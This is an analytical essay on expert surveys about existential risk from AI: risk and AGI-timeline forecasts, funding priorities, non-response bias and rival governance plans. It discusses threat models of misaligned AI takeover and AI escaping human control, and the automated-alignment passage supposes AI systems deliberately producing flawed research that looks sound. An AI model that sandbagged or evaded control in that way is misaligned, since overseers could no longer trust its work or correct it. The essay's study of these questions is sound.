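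| Forecast | Median | Mean | Middle half of answers | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34.1% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year with a 50% chance of AGI | 2033 | 2034.3 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Year with a 25% chance of AGI | 2030 | 2030.0 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |

The mean risk estimate is nine percentage points above the median because some respondents gave very high figures. Nine of the 59 said 70 per cent or more, while the most common answers were between 20 and 29 per cent.

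The risk question doesn't mention AI, so 25 per cent is not strictly an estimate of the risk from AI. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause and was mostly worried about the indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One didn't count any future in which human preferences, after reflection, still have a major influence, even if people like those alive today are gone. Another put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Two people who expect the same future could therefore give very different probabilities.

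The definition of AGI affected the dates too. Several respondents said that including physical work had made their estimates later. One would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone, because they expected robots to take the longest. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *ai and the future of national security*, a survey of national security professionals, the median best guess for AGI was 2032. The similar dates suggest that people outside the summit's community also expect AGI in the early 2030s. The one-year difference between the surveys means little, because including physical work can move a forecast by up to three years.

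Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of risk. The correlation was −0.25, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect negative one. Squaring it gives 0.0625, so differences in timelines account for about 6 per cent of the variance in the risk estimates. The other 94 per cent comes from other beliefs, different readings of the question and noise.

The correlation is also uncertain because the sample is small. The usual way to calculate a margin of error is to convert the correlation *r* to a quantity whose errors are close to a bell curve:

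z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ × ln(0.75 / 1.25) ≈ −0.255.

With 59 people, the standard error of the transformed correlation is 1/√(59 − 3) ≈ 0.134. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about −0.52 to +0.01, which converts back to correlations from −0.48 to +0.01. The interval just includes zero, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate negative correlation to none. It also understates the uncertainty, because it treats the 59 people as a random sample of some larger group.

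A correlation of this size would make only a modest difference to anyone's forecast. The middle half of the AGI dates spans five years, which suggests a standard deviation of about four. The standard deviation of the risk estimates was 24.2 points, so each extra year before AGI goes with a change of roughly

−0.25 × 24.2 / 4 ≈ −1.5 percentage points.

On average, an attendee who expects AGI five years later than another gives a risk estimate about eight points lower. Two attendees with the same timeline could easily differ by more than that.

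### More, less or the same

The main question was whether the community tackling existential risks should, "on the current margin", direct more or fewer resources to each of several risks and fields. The organisers scored the answers from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more") and averaged them.

A question about the margin is a question about the next unit of money or effort, and the answer depends on what a problem already receives. Suppose that spending x million dollars on one problem produces 10√x units of benefit, and spending the same amount on another produces 4√x. The square root means that each extra dollar does less than the one before. At any equal level of spending, the first problem is the better investment. But suppose it already gets $100 million and the second gets $4 million. The next million is worth about

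10 / (2√100) = 0.5 units for the first problem, and

4 / (2√4) = 1 unit for the second.

Someone who believes these figures should ask for more money for the second problem, even though they think work on the first has done far more good (100 units against 8). That would hold only until spending on the second problem reached $16 million, when the next dollar would do as much good on either problem. A score on the summit's scale shows the direction in which spending should change but not the amount, and it applies only to the spending that respondents had in mind in February 2026.

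The highest-scoring category was AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize power and perhaps set up a permanent authoritarian state. It averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents (73 per cent) wanted more or much more for it. If everyone answered, that mean corresponds to a total of 46 points. The 43 supporters must have contributed at least 43 points, so either very few of them chose "much more" or other people's negative answers offset most of the extra points. Support was broad, but it may not have been very strong.

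Hadshar (2025) argues in *Extreme power concentration* that this risk would be new in scale. Wealth and power are already very unequally distributed, but no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. Advanced AI could allow far greater concentration.

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, by the research group Forethought, adds a reason to worry about human takeover at least as much as AI takeover. People fall well short of their own moral standards, while current models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people, so a future AI system might rule better than a randomly chosen human. But Forethought cautions that developers will train future systems much more heavily on economically useful tasks and spend a smaller share of training on making them helpful, honest and harmless, which could make them less nice.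 The argument also assumes that an AI that seizes power would resemble the well-behaved models people use now, but seizing power would itself show that it differs from them in one important way.

"Better futures" work averaged +0.51. The name comes from Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays about improving the futures in which humanity survives, rather than making survival more likely. The case for it rests partly on how much room there is for improvement. Suppose humanity has a 75 per cent chance of getting through the century, and that the futures in which it does are worth on average 40 per cent of the best one possible. The expected value is

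0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30.

Removing all the risk would raise it to 0.40, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.75. These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks survival would nearly always lead to an excellent future gets the opposite result. Forethought also concludes that work on better futures is probably harder to make progress on than preventing catastrophe but more neglected, and gives the two broadly similar priority.

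Misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals their developers did not intend take control, averaged −0.14. The organisers thought this was perhaps the most surprising result for such an audience, since this danger brought many people into AI safety. But the score is close to zero, and would have been exactly zero if eight of the 59 people had answered one step higher.

Some respondents gave reasons for their scores that had little to do with how dangerous a problem is. One considered every issue on the list extremely important and scored them mainly by how neglected they seemed. Another wanted to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably handle it, whereas the danger of an authoritarian state was more likely to come from those agencies. A third wanted to spend more on the risk of human takeover, partly because politicians and the public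 might understand it more easily.

Two respondents grouped the work differently from the survey. One would have made a slowdown or pause in AI development a separate category and given it "much more". The other regarded digital sentience (the possibility that AI systems have experiences that matter morally) as part of better futures. The survey scored those two categories separately, so anyone who shared this view could support the same work twice.

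### A split by timelines

The average score for misaligned AI takeover combines two groups that leaned in opposite directions. Respondents who thought AGI would be at least 50 per cent likely by the end of 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who gave a later date leaned substantially towards fewer. The organisers conclude that the second group accounts for almost all of the negative score.

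Many different splits could produce the same overall mean. Because the median date was 2033, at most 29 of the 59 respondents can have been in the earlier group. If that group had 29 people and averaged +0.3, the other 30 would have to average about −0.56 to produce −0.14 overall. A funder who saw only the overall mean might conclude that attendees were nearly indifferent, when many wanted a change.

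The dividing line is a weak point in this analysis. It separates someone who answered 2032 from someone who answered 2033, though they hardly disagree, and groups the second person with someone who answered 2045. The organisers don't explain why they chose that year. An analyst who tries several dividing lines can usually find one that makes a difference look larger, so it would help to see how the scores change across the whole range of dates. The result is still useful because it gives a possible reason for the disagreement, which a later survey could test with a dividing line fixed in advance.

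### Growing the total or dividing it

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum was not surprised by the negative score and guessed that attendees had understood the question in different ways. Some may have assumed that the community's resources could grow, and asked for more of nearly everything. Others may have assumed a fixed total, in which case a consistent respondent who wanted more of one category had to give another a negative score. The commenter also thought the guest list favoured one school of thought.

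Ten invented respondents show how much this matters. They agree on everything. All ten think that work on misaligned AI takeover should expand if the community gets more resources, and all ten would take a little from it to pay for neglected problems if the total stays the same. Six of them assume a fixed total and answer −1. The other four assume a growing one and answer +1. The mean is

(6 × (−1) + 4 × (+1)) / 10 = −0.2.

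Anyone who saw these answers would think the group was divided and leaned slightly towards cuts, even though its members do not disagree. The summit's mean of −0.14 could have arisen in the same way, for example if 33 people answered −1, 25 answered +1 and one answered 0.

This possibility weakens the claim that attendees wanted to spend less on misaligned AI, but it doesn't easily explain the split by timelines. It would do so only if people with longer timelines were more likely to assume a fixed total. They might be, for instance if people who expect AGI soon also expect the field's funding to grow rapidly, but nobody has shown this. A real disagreement seems the simpler explanation for at least part of the split.

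The order of the categories is also more reliable than whether a score is above or below zero. Someone who answers +1 to everything pulls all the averages towards +1, which brings them closer together but can't change their order. So the 0.92-point gap between human takeover and misaligned AI takeover is better evidence of what attendees preferred than the minus sign on the second score.

The organisers could find out how much of the −0.14 comes from the wording by comparing two groups in the existing data. Respondents who never chose "less" probably assumed that resources could grow, while those whose increases and cuts roughly balance probably assumed a fixed total. A future survey could more simply state the assumption in the question, or ask respondents where they would move $1 million and which category they would take it from. The 2023 expert poll gave respondents a baseline.

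### Picking three sub-fields

The organisers also listed 14 sub-fields and asked respondents to choose up to three that were most important to give significantly more resources. Of the 58 who answered, most support went to advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States, all of which involve working with governments, companies or the public. Technical AI safety research came tenth, with 15 per cent.

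If all 58 people had used all three choices, they would have made 174 choices, or about 12 for each of the 14 sub-fields. On average, 21 per cent of people would have chosen each sub-field. Only 15 per cent, or about nine people, chose technical research, three fewer than that average. (Nine out of 58 is 15.5 per cent, which would normally round to 16, so the report may have divided by all 59 respondents.) The average would be lower if many people made fewer than three choices. If everyone had made two, it would be 14 per cent, and technical research would be about average despite its low rank.

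The limit of three choices also hides what each attendee would have ranked fourth. If every attendee thought technical research was the fourth most deserving sub-field, it would have scored 0 per cent. The organisers made this more likely by splitting political and institutional work into several sub-fields. Someone who favours that work could use all three choices on advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy, and have none left for anything technical. The result is good evidence that attendees saw institutional work as short of resources, but poor evidence that they wanted less technical research, because they had no way to ask for a cut.

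Some respondents explained their choices. One wanted to prepare for a serious but survivable AI crisis, because society's response might depend on what people had done beforehand. OllieRodriguez, who ran the survey, made a related point after a wave of AI security incidents, including one that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incidents looked like the public but survivable display of misalignment that an earlier forum post had described, and he thought the field might have been better prepared if more people had read the post.

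Another respondent said the answer depended heavily on who gave the money and how. This person thought China-US relations were highly important and wanted more effort to recruit experienced people who could start and lead organisations, rather than more programmes for beginners. They thought most existing AI safety fellowships serve as internship schemes for AI companies, which is fine but not enough. Two people who both choose recruitment as a sub-field might therefore want to fund very different programmes.

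### Agreements and disputes in the memos

Attendees also wrote memos for one another, and the organisers' report summarises the common themes. It doesn't give the number of memos on each side, so the agreements it describes rest on the organisers' judgement of what people wrote. OllieRodriguez called the summary accurate, if rough, and said his main impression from running the survey was that views varied widely. Attendees could vote on the memos, and those urging more attention to risks from aligned AI (AI that does what its controllers want) got many votes.

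These risks include concentrated power and authoritarian rule that nobody can later undo. There was broad agreement in the memos that these risks could matter as much as misalignment and deserved much more attention, which fits the high score for human takeover. An AI system that reliably obeys its owner avoids misalignment but is also more useful to a would-be dictator.

Attendees also largely agreed that AI safety was short of talented people rather than money. If the memos are right, "resources" in the survey should mean mainly people, who are harder to redirect than money. A foundation can redirect a grant within months, but a researcher who has spent years studying neural networks can't quickly become a specialist in constitutional law. A reader of the results asked which talents were missing and whether the field lacked only people who could lead organisations. The summary doesn't answer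 either question, and "talent" is too broad to guide recruiters.

On company safety, the memos treated current testing and voluntary commitments as necessary but insufficient, and called for independent oversight and more systematic transparency. Several memos proposed crisis plans, exercises about the world after AGI, and systems to help society withstand shocks. The organisers took these proposals as a sign that attendees cared more about preparing for several futures than about predicting the right one.

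Multiple memos also argued that developers were shaping the character of AI systems (their values and habits of behaviour) without much thought about the long-term consequences. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, which began as a memo for the 2025 leaders' forum, had already listed AI character and human power concentration among the neglected problems that effective altruists should take up.

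Attendees disagreed more about progress on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some thought the problem could be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour seen in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Others thought current models were already meaningfully misaligned and that the same faults would threaten humanity's survival in more capable systems. Both sides could accept the same test results and still disagree about whether methods that work on today's models will work on much stronger ones.

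They also disagreed about automated alignment research, in which AI systems do much of the work of making their successors safe. Some memos presented it as a workable strategy. Others expressed doubt that it differed from building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and hoping it turns out to be safe.

The optimistic case for automating alignment research starts with research that people can check by experiment or mathematical proof. AI systems could do much of this work, and people could use the results to safely automate conceptual research, which is harder to check. The plan fails if nobody can tell good conceptual research from bad, or if the AI systems deliberately produce flawed work that looks sound. Bowkis, Marie_DB and colleagues (2026), who work on alignment at the UK's AI Security Institute, took up the question three months after the summit in *Automated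 Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They accept that AI research agents may help to align a superintelligence, but expect this to be harder than its supporters believe.

The dispute affects what deserves more money now. Someone who trusts AI systems to do most of the research later has less reason to hire human alignment researchers today, but may want to fund better ways of checking the AI systems' work.

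## Who is asked and who answers

These surveys record only the opinions of specialists who were invited and replied. Organisers usually publish how many invitees didn't reply, but they can't say how many knowledgeable people they overlooked, because nobody has a list of everyone who works on AI governance.

### How far silence can move a result

| Poll | Asked | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
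| Effective altruism leaders, 2019 | 56 | 33 | 59% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2022 | 229 | 107 | 47% |
| Justen and colleagues, AI safety experts, 2023 | 54 | 19 | 35% |
| Schuett and colleagues, safety practices | 92 | 51 | 55% |
| Effective altruism leaders, 2024 | 39 | 25 | 64% |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | not published | at least 59 | unknown |
| Institute for Security and Technology, 2026 | 350 | 111 | 32% |

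If the 2026 summit had about 160 attendees, as the 2023 edition did, the 59 published answers came from 37 per cent of them.

Suppose that 70 per cent of Rethink Priorities' 107 respondents, or 75 people, favoured funding some goal. The other 122 invitees might all have opposed it or all have favoured it, so support among the 229 lies somewhere between

75 / 229 ≈ 33% and

(75 + 122) / 229 ≈ 86%.

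The range is 53 points wide because 53 per cent of the invitees didn't reply, and it would be just as wide if all the respondents had agreed. The usual margin of error, about six points either way, doesn't apply because the 107 respondents chose to reply rather than being picked at random from Rethink Priorities' list.

In the 2023 poll of AI safety experts, about eight of the 19 respondents wanted the field to pace itself. Support among all 54 invitees could have been anywhere from 15 to 80 per cent, depending on the views of the 35 who didn't respond. Only 14 people answered Justen and colleagues' question about whether engaging with effective altruism makes people's AI safety work better or worse, and most of them thought it made the work better. The organisers warned that staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism are less likely to know experts who think the opposite. Such experts presumably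 also have less reason to fill in a form from the Centre, which would skew the result further towards "better".

### Narrowing the range

It is implausible that all 122 people who did not respond to Rethink Priorities' survey disagreed with the majority of respondents, but narrowing the range of possible support among all invitees requires either an assumption about the non-respondents or some evidence. If support among them was within 20 points of the respondents' 70 per cent, support among all invitees was between 59 and 81 per cent, which is still a majority. Someone who suspects that sceptics ignored the invitation has no reason to accept that assumption.

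Evidence would be better. A pollster could draw 40 of the 122 by lot and telephone them with a single question. If all 40 answered and 20 of them favoured the goal, the best estimate for the whole list would be

(75 + 0.5 × 122) / 229 ≈ 59%,

with a margin of error of about seven points. Forty short calls would have cut a 53-point range to about 14 points.

An easier check uses the invitation list. The organisers know where each invitee works, so they can compare reply rates between, say, company staff and academics. If company staff replied less often, the organisers can give their answers more weight. This weighting only works if the company staff who replied have similar views to those who didn't.

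Paying participants may also raise response rates. A commenter on a large survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts put its payments to participants at $138,000. Worried about who had not replied, the commenter suggested drawing a random sample of perhaps 4,000 researchers and paying each of them much more. But when the Institute for Security and Technology offered $150 for a survey of 30 to 50 minutes, fewer than a third of the people it invited completed it, although current and former officials are probably harder to persuade with money than researchers.

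None of these remedies covers people who were never on the list. If the field had 500 specialists rather than 229, the same 75 supporters would be consistent with anything from 15 to 94 per cent support.

### The dispute over the summit's guests

In a comment on the 2026 summit results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called Jan described the survey as something of an echo chamber. Jan argued that the organisers chose guests partly because they agreed with a set of ideas common around two of the community's hubs, the Constellation research centre in Berkeley and the Trajan House offices in Oxford. The organisers then told the guests to read memos by some of the most central people in that circle, polled them, and presented the answers as the view of the field's leaders, according to Jan. Several widely read memos had urged more attention to AI-enabled human takeover, the category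 that later scored highest. Jan found the exercise useful in some sense but guessed that the guests represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

OllieRodriguez, who ran the survey, conceded that the agenda included talks on human takeover, that some of the most popular memos stressed it, and that some people answered after reading them. But he thought many had probably answered before they engaged with the memos and before the full agenda was out, though he didn't have complete data. The organisers had highlighted certain memos only at the start and soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes. Some of the highlighted memos got fewer votes than others. He had also commissioned the question partly because he kept hearing disagreements about how the field divides its resources, so he expected many attendees to have thought about it already.

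The point about timing is easy to test, since survey software normally records when each person submits. If those who answered before the memos went up scored human takeover about as highly as those who answered later, the memos made little difference. The votes are weaker evidence, because if the organisers had picked guests who shared a view, those guests would naturally vote for memos that expressed it. Even if everyone had finished the survey before reading any memos, that would not address the first part of Jan's complaint, which is about who was invited.

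On that part OllieRodriguez said the description was fair for an event about existential risk. Another commenter replied that he had misread the objection, because several groups that say they care about existential risk don't fit the circle Jan had described. The commenter listed five:

- people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation deeply pessimistic about anyone building superintelligence
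- Pause AI, a campaign to halt the development of the most powerful systems
- academic machine learning researchers
- people who study how many AI systems interact, and the social and political side of safety (the commenter put Jan and themselves here)
- people around Anthropic, who tend to look more kindly on racing to build powerful AI.

One attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented. If that impression is right, the attendees were neither an insular group nor a cross-section of the field. The gaps could well have affected the results. For example, supporters of Pause AI would presumably have pressed for a slowdown, which the survey didn't offer as a category.

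The same commenter objected more strongly to the organisers calling the result the view of "AI safety leaders". They argued that only a few people in each group lead its thinking, and that a poll of any gathering as large as the summit averages those people's answers with many others. The commenter suggested that a better test of the guest list would be whether it included the strongest critics of the prevailing view from each group, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's circle or Dan Hendrycks from academic machine learning. They didn't know who had been invited but guessed that the summit would get a middling mark.

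If five of the 59 respondents had switched from "more" to "much less" on human takeover, the mean would have fallen by 15/59, or about 0.25 points on a scale from −2 to +2. Human takeover would still have had a clearly positive score even if five of the field's most original thinkers considered the whole priority a mistake. But inviting only the famous critics would produce a poll of perhaps a dozen people, and their averages would mean even less. Readers can learn more about those critics' views from their arguments. A mean is more useful for learning what the wider group, which will do most of the field's work, is inclined to support.

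A commenter called titotal argued that the problem is broader, because people who aren't very worried about AI seldom become leaders in AI safety, so a poll of them will produce high estimates of risk. The same applies to timelines to a lesser extent, since someone who thinks human-level AI is far away has less reason to enter the field. People who worry mainly about the harm AI does today often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

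### Asking national security professionals instead

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 people, 16 of them by interview, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the 111, 87 per cent work or have worked for the US government, and half of those have served for ten years or more. Among those with government experience, 47 per cent have worked in the Department of Defense, 36 per cent in the State Department and 33 per cent in the Executive Office of the President. The respondents include retired generals and former under-secretaries.

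The institute invited people through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so this is not a random sample of American officials either. It warns that people who already see AI as an important policy issue may be overrepresented. More than 93 per cent of participants had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way. The money came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit behind a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

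The survey had more than 70 questions on threats, forecasts, warfare and policy, with optional parts for specialists in cybersecurity, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons. Few resemble the questions in the community's own polls. Respondents did divide 100 points of funding, but among six pairings of AI with another technology, such as robotics or quantum computing, so their answers concern what to build rather than which risks to reduce. AI for software and cybersecurity got the most, an average of 22 points, compared with about 17 under an even split. Asked about speed and safety in AI development, 38 per cent wanted an even balance, 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 29 per cent towards speed.

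The institute also combined the answers to two other questions. One asked for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. The other asked how high a risk of catastrophe would be tolerable in exchange for the wealth and power that come with leading in AI. Among people who answered both, 61 per cent "rate the catastrophe risk at or above the level they themselves deem acceptable".

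Only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both questions. The published percentages imply that 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine put it in the same range and 22 put it lower. The 61 per cent who put it in the same range or higher are therefore 34 people, or 31 per cent of everyone who took the survey. If the other 55 had given concrete answers to both questions, the share could have been anywhere from 31 to 80 per cent. The missing answers probably weren't random, since 24 per cent of those who answered the question about acceptable risk said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

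The nine people in the middle matter because respondents chose ranges, not exact figures. Someone who picked "one to under five per cent" both times might think the risk is 2 per cent and be willing to accept 4. In all, 45 per cent gave an estimate clearly above their limit, which is not a majority, despite the reference to "most experts" in a heading in the report's appendix. An estimate can exceed a limit as easily because the limit is low as because the estimate is high. About 35 per cent would accept less than a 1 per cent risk, and anyone among them who put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent counts towards the 61.

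*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, omits the condition about answering both questions and attributes the view to "a majority of national security experts". It also says that 33 per cent of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. In the full report, 33 per cent is the median probability respondents gave, and the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent.

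Respondents thought well of safeguards in principle but had much less faith in the institutions that would have to use them. About three quarters gave model testing and evaluation a four or five out of five for effectiveness against catastrophic risks, and technical safeguards were rated nearly as highly. But 59 per cent named the speed of response among the largest gaps in defending against AI threats, and 48 per cent named legal and regulatory frameworks. In written answers, several said that the government can't test AI systems independently of the companies that sell them, and that nobody has a procedure for acting on signs that control is slipping. Among the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity part, none was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its intended scope in cyberspace, and almost half said it would depend entirely on how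 the system was implemented. The responses predate a series of security incidents that companies disclosed in July and August 2026, which the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, was sure would have influenced the results.

The comparison with the summit supports only half of titotal's argument. The two groups expect AGI within a year of each other, but they seem to disagree widely about how dangerous it will be. The median summit respondent gave a 25 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. In the national security survey, most respondents put the chance of AI-driven extinction in the next 50 years below 1 per cent, and 26 per cent put the chance of the catastrophe with 10 million deaths at 10 per cent or more. The questions differ, and disempowerment could account for much of the summit's figure, but a gap this large probably also reflects who took part in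 each survey.

The groups also worry about different dangers. National security respondents most often put misuse by adversaries among their top three threats (72 per cent did), while summit attendees most wanted extra effort on people using AI to seize power. One attendee had suggested that this threat was likely to come from national security agencies themselves. When the institute asked which uses of AI should be off limits, 96 per cent of respondents said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. A ban on AI in mass surveillance had the least support, at 52 per cent. Mass surveillance would be very useful to an authoritarian government, so a funder worried about such a government shouldn't rely on the national security group alone for advice.

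### Officials and experts elsewhere

Other researchers have surveyed people further from the AI governance community, though they mostly asked about risks and rules rather than what to fund. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed local US policymakers in 2022 and 2023. The two rounds give some evidence of how opinion changed, which a single survey like the one on 53 goals can't provide. But local officials have little say over chip exports or agreements with China, so their views are a poor guide to those goals.

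*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked 76 experts to judge 27 measures against four kinds of risk named in the EU's AI Act, including disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. The survey drew its experts from five fields: AI safety; critical infrastructure; democratic processes; discrimination and bias; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Recruiting by field doesn't make a sample random, but it stops one circle of acquaintances from supplying nearly all the answers. Respondents could also mark a measure as technically infeasible, so doubts about feasibility didn't have to lower its effectiveness score.

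In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how the group responded. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports three rounds with 272 experts from around the world, held in late 2025. They rated 24 risks and judged who is most vulnerable to each and who is most responsible for dealing with it. For 18 of the 24, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome in the next five years above 10 per cent if business continues as usual. The study set a much lower bar for catastrophe than the national security survey, whose results sound far less alarming. According to *New paper*, a summary of the study, an outcome was catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, so a severe cyberattack that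 killed nobody could qualify.

Unlike the summit's organisers, Schuett and colleagues asked their 51 respondents for permission to publish their names, and 33 agreed. One reader of the summit results said they put little trust in anonymous AI safety "experts", and a list of names at least lets such a reader see which organisations and schools of thought took part. Officials still in office could rarely agree to be named, and the Institute for Security and Technology promised all its respondents confidentiality.

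China is the largest gap in who gets surveyed. All of the institute's respondents were based in the United States, and 54 per cent of those who answered thought AI would make escalation between the United States and China more likely. There seems to be no comparable published poll of Chinese officials, so nobody can check whether they expect the same.

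## Why specialists disagree: rival plans and the beliefs beneath them

Two specialists can both want to reduce existential risk from AI, read the same papers and still rank the same goals in opposite orders, because each judges a goal by what it adds to their own plan. Better sampling would not remove this disagreement. For example, a bigger American lead in AI is essential to Marsh's Plan B, but much less useful to someone who hopes for a lasting balance of power between the United States and China.

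### Three theories of victory

Convergence Analysis asks a lot of the endgame in a theory of victory. Existential risk from AI must stay so low that the expected time until failure is hundreds or thousands of years, because even a small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent every year, the expected wait is 100 years, and the chance of lasting 500 years is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

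At 0.1 per cent a year, the expected wait is 1,000 years and the chance of lasting 500 years is about 61 per cent. The endgame must also leave humanity free to change course later, so a permanent dictatorship would not count, however safe it was. The strategy for getting there must be believable and include actions people can take. This rules out persuading every AI company to stop at once voluntarily, which isn't believable, and hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier, which gives people nothing to do.

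Convergence Analysis discusses three candidates. One is a moratorium, in which countries agree to stop AI development above some threshold indefinitely. People could still use less powerful systems, and could lift the ban once they had good safeguards. A moratorium would be hard to enforce because states have strong reasons to build advanced AI before their rivals do, and an international body would need real control over computing power. One reader of the proposal thought a permanent ban would also require control over personal computers, because better algorithms might eventually let a home computer run a dangerous model. For a temporary ban, the reader thought controlling data centres for ten or twenty years would probably be enough.

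An "AI leviathan" is an advanced AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. The first developer of transformative AI could impose it, or several developers could set it up together. Bertrand Russell similarly proposed, shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, that the United States could use its temporary nuclear monopoly to make other countries disarm or join a close alliance, by war if necessary. A leviathan doesn't need worldwide consent, but its builders have to get it right because mistakes may be impossible to correct afterwards.

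Defensive acceleration means speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as cybersecurity and protection against engineered diseases, until the defensive uses of AI permanently outpace the offensive ones. Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, introduced the term. The plan would not permanently ban any technology. But companies pursue profit, and people can't always tell in advance whether a technology will mostly help attackers or defenders.

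Convergence Analysis doesn't choose among these plans, but it offers a rule for comparing two of them. Under this rule, a leviathan isn't worth it if the first transformative AI is more likely to pursue harmful goals than a moratorium is to succeed. The rule can give the wrong answer. Suppose the first system has a 30 per cent chance of pursuing harmful goals and a moratorium has a 20 per cent chance of success. The rule favours the moratorium, but if harmful goals are the only way a leviathan can fail, the leviathan has a 70 per cent chance of success. The rule should instead compare each plan's chance of success.

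Even this simple version can lead two people who care equally about survival to favour opposing plans. A specialist who puts *p* at 20 per cent and *q* at 10 expects a leviathan to succeed eight times as often as a moratorium, and will want a trustworthy developer to get far ahead. A colleague who puts *p* at 70 per cent and *q* at 40 gives the moratorium a 40 per cent chance of success and the leviathan only 30, and will want better ways to track AI chips.

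A goal that helps one plan can also harm another. The reader who raised the problem of home computers favoured a leviathan, and thought that many steps towards defensive acceleration would undermine it. Convergence Analysis suggests looking for work that helps several plans at once, such as raising public awareness of the risk or strengthening the organisations that work on AI governance. If there is too little such work, it may be better to back one plan, or a few compatible ones, and accept the harm to the others.

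### Perspectives and visions

People usually hold a plan together with a set of related opinions. Matthijs Maas, in *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance*, calls such a set a strategic perspective and describes 15 of them. Each is a cluster of correlated views with four parts:

- assumptions about the technology and about the politics around it
- a loose story of what solving the problem would look like
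- historical analogies
- intermediate goals, with actions that could be taken soon to reach them.

The analogies set this apart from a theory of victory. Someone who compares AI with nuclear weapons will look to treaties and inspectors, while someone who compares it with aviation will expect engineers to learn from accidents. Even if both accept the same forecast of how fast AI will improve, their analogies lead them to different policies, partly by suggesting which policies to consider.

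Maas built his map from his own research and more than two years of conversations. He calls it "attempted theory-building" in his introduction, *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*. The map shows which combinations of views make sense together, but not how many people hold each combination. The word "correlated" also doesn't explain why the views go together. A belief about the technology may lead someone to a goal, or they may have picked up both from the same colleagues.

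Maas doubts that the field needs everyone to share one perspective. He distinguishes between clarity, which means having at least one well-grounded account of what to do, consensus, which means nearly everyone accepts the same account, and coherence, which only requires that different groups' actions don't catastrophically interfere with one another. A field with several clear but conflicting perspectives might do well if it were coherent. In reply to a reader, he added that people can work across several perspectives at once, and that this is probably wise while so much remains uncertain. A poll that asks respondents to name their plan can record such a mixture only if it allows more than one answer.

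Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describe nine strategic visions, which differ in the extent and form of government involvement, how centralised AI development is, and how states relate to one another over powerful AI. According to *Visions of Victory*, a unit in a BlueDot training course, the institute's report maps them on two axes, from private to government control and from centralised to distributed development. The axes are independent, since a government could run a single national project or supervise many competing companies, and one private company could get far ahead without state involvement.

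Delaney and colleagues rate each of nine visions red, yellow or green on four things: the risk that misaligned AI takes over, the risk of war, the risk that a small group gains too much power, and feasibility. The 36 ratings are the researchers' own judgements, which they label subjective. They did not poll anyone, so a green rating means that four people who know the field well find that part of a vision promising.

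Colours also leave readers to decide how the risks trade off. In an invented example, vision X carries a 5 per cent risk of AI takeover and a 10 per cent risk of permanent dictatorship, while vision Y carries 10 and 4 per cent. Someone who considers dictatorship as bad as takeover compares

5 + 10 = 15 for X with 10 + 4 = 14 for Y,

and chooses Y. Someone who considers it half as bad compares

5 + 5 = 10 for X with 10 + 2 = 12 for Y,

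and chooses X. They accept the same forecasts and still want different futures.

Different forecasts are only part of the reason specialists disagree. Delaney and colleagues describe the cruxes between their visions as empirical uncertainties, including how much AI will change relations between states. They say a person's view of the cruxes helps determine which vision they favour, and that the vision informs their policy goals. Other factors could also matter, such as how bad the person thinks each outcome would be.

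### How a belief favours a plan

*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* uses the term "strategic parameters" for uncertain features of the world that matter to AI governance. Planners combine different values of these parameters into scenarios, then check how each strategy would fare. If each parameter can be high or low, two parameters produce four scenarios, but ten produce 1,024, which is too many to reason through one by one.

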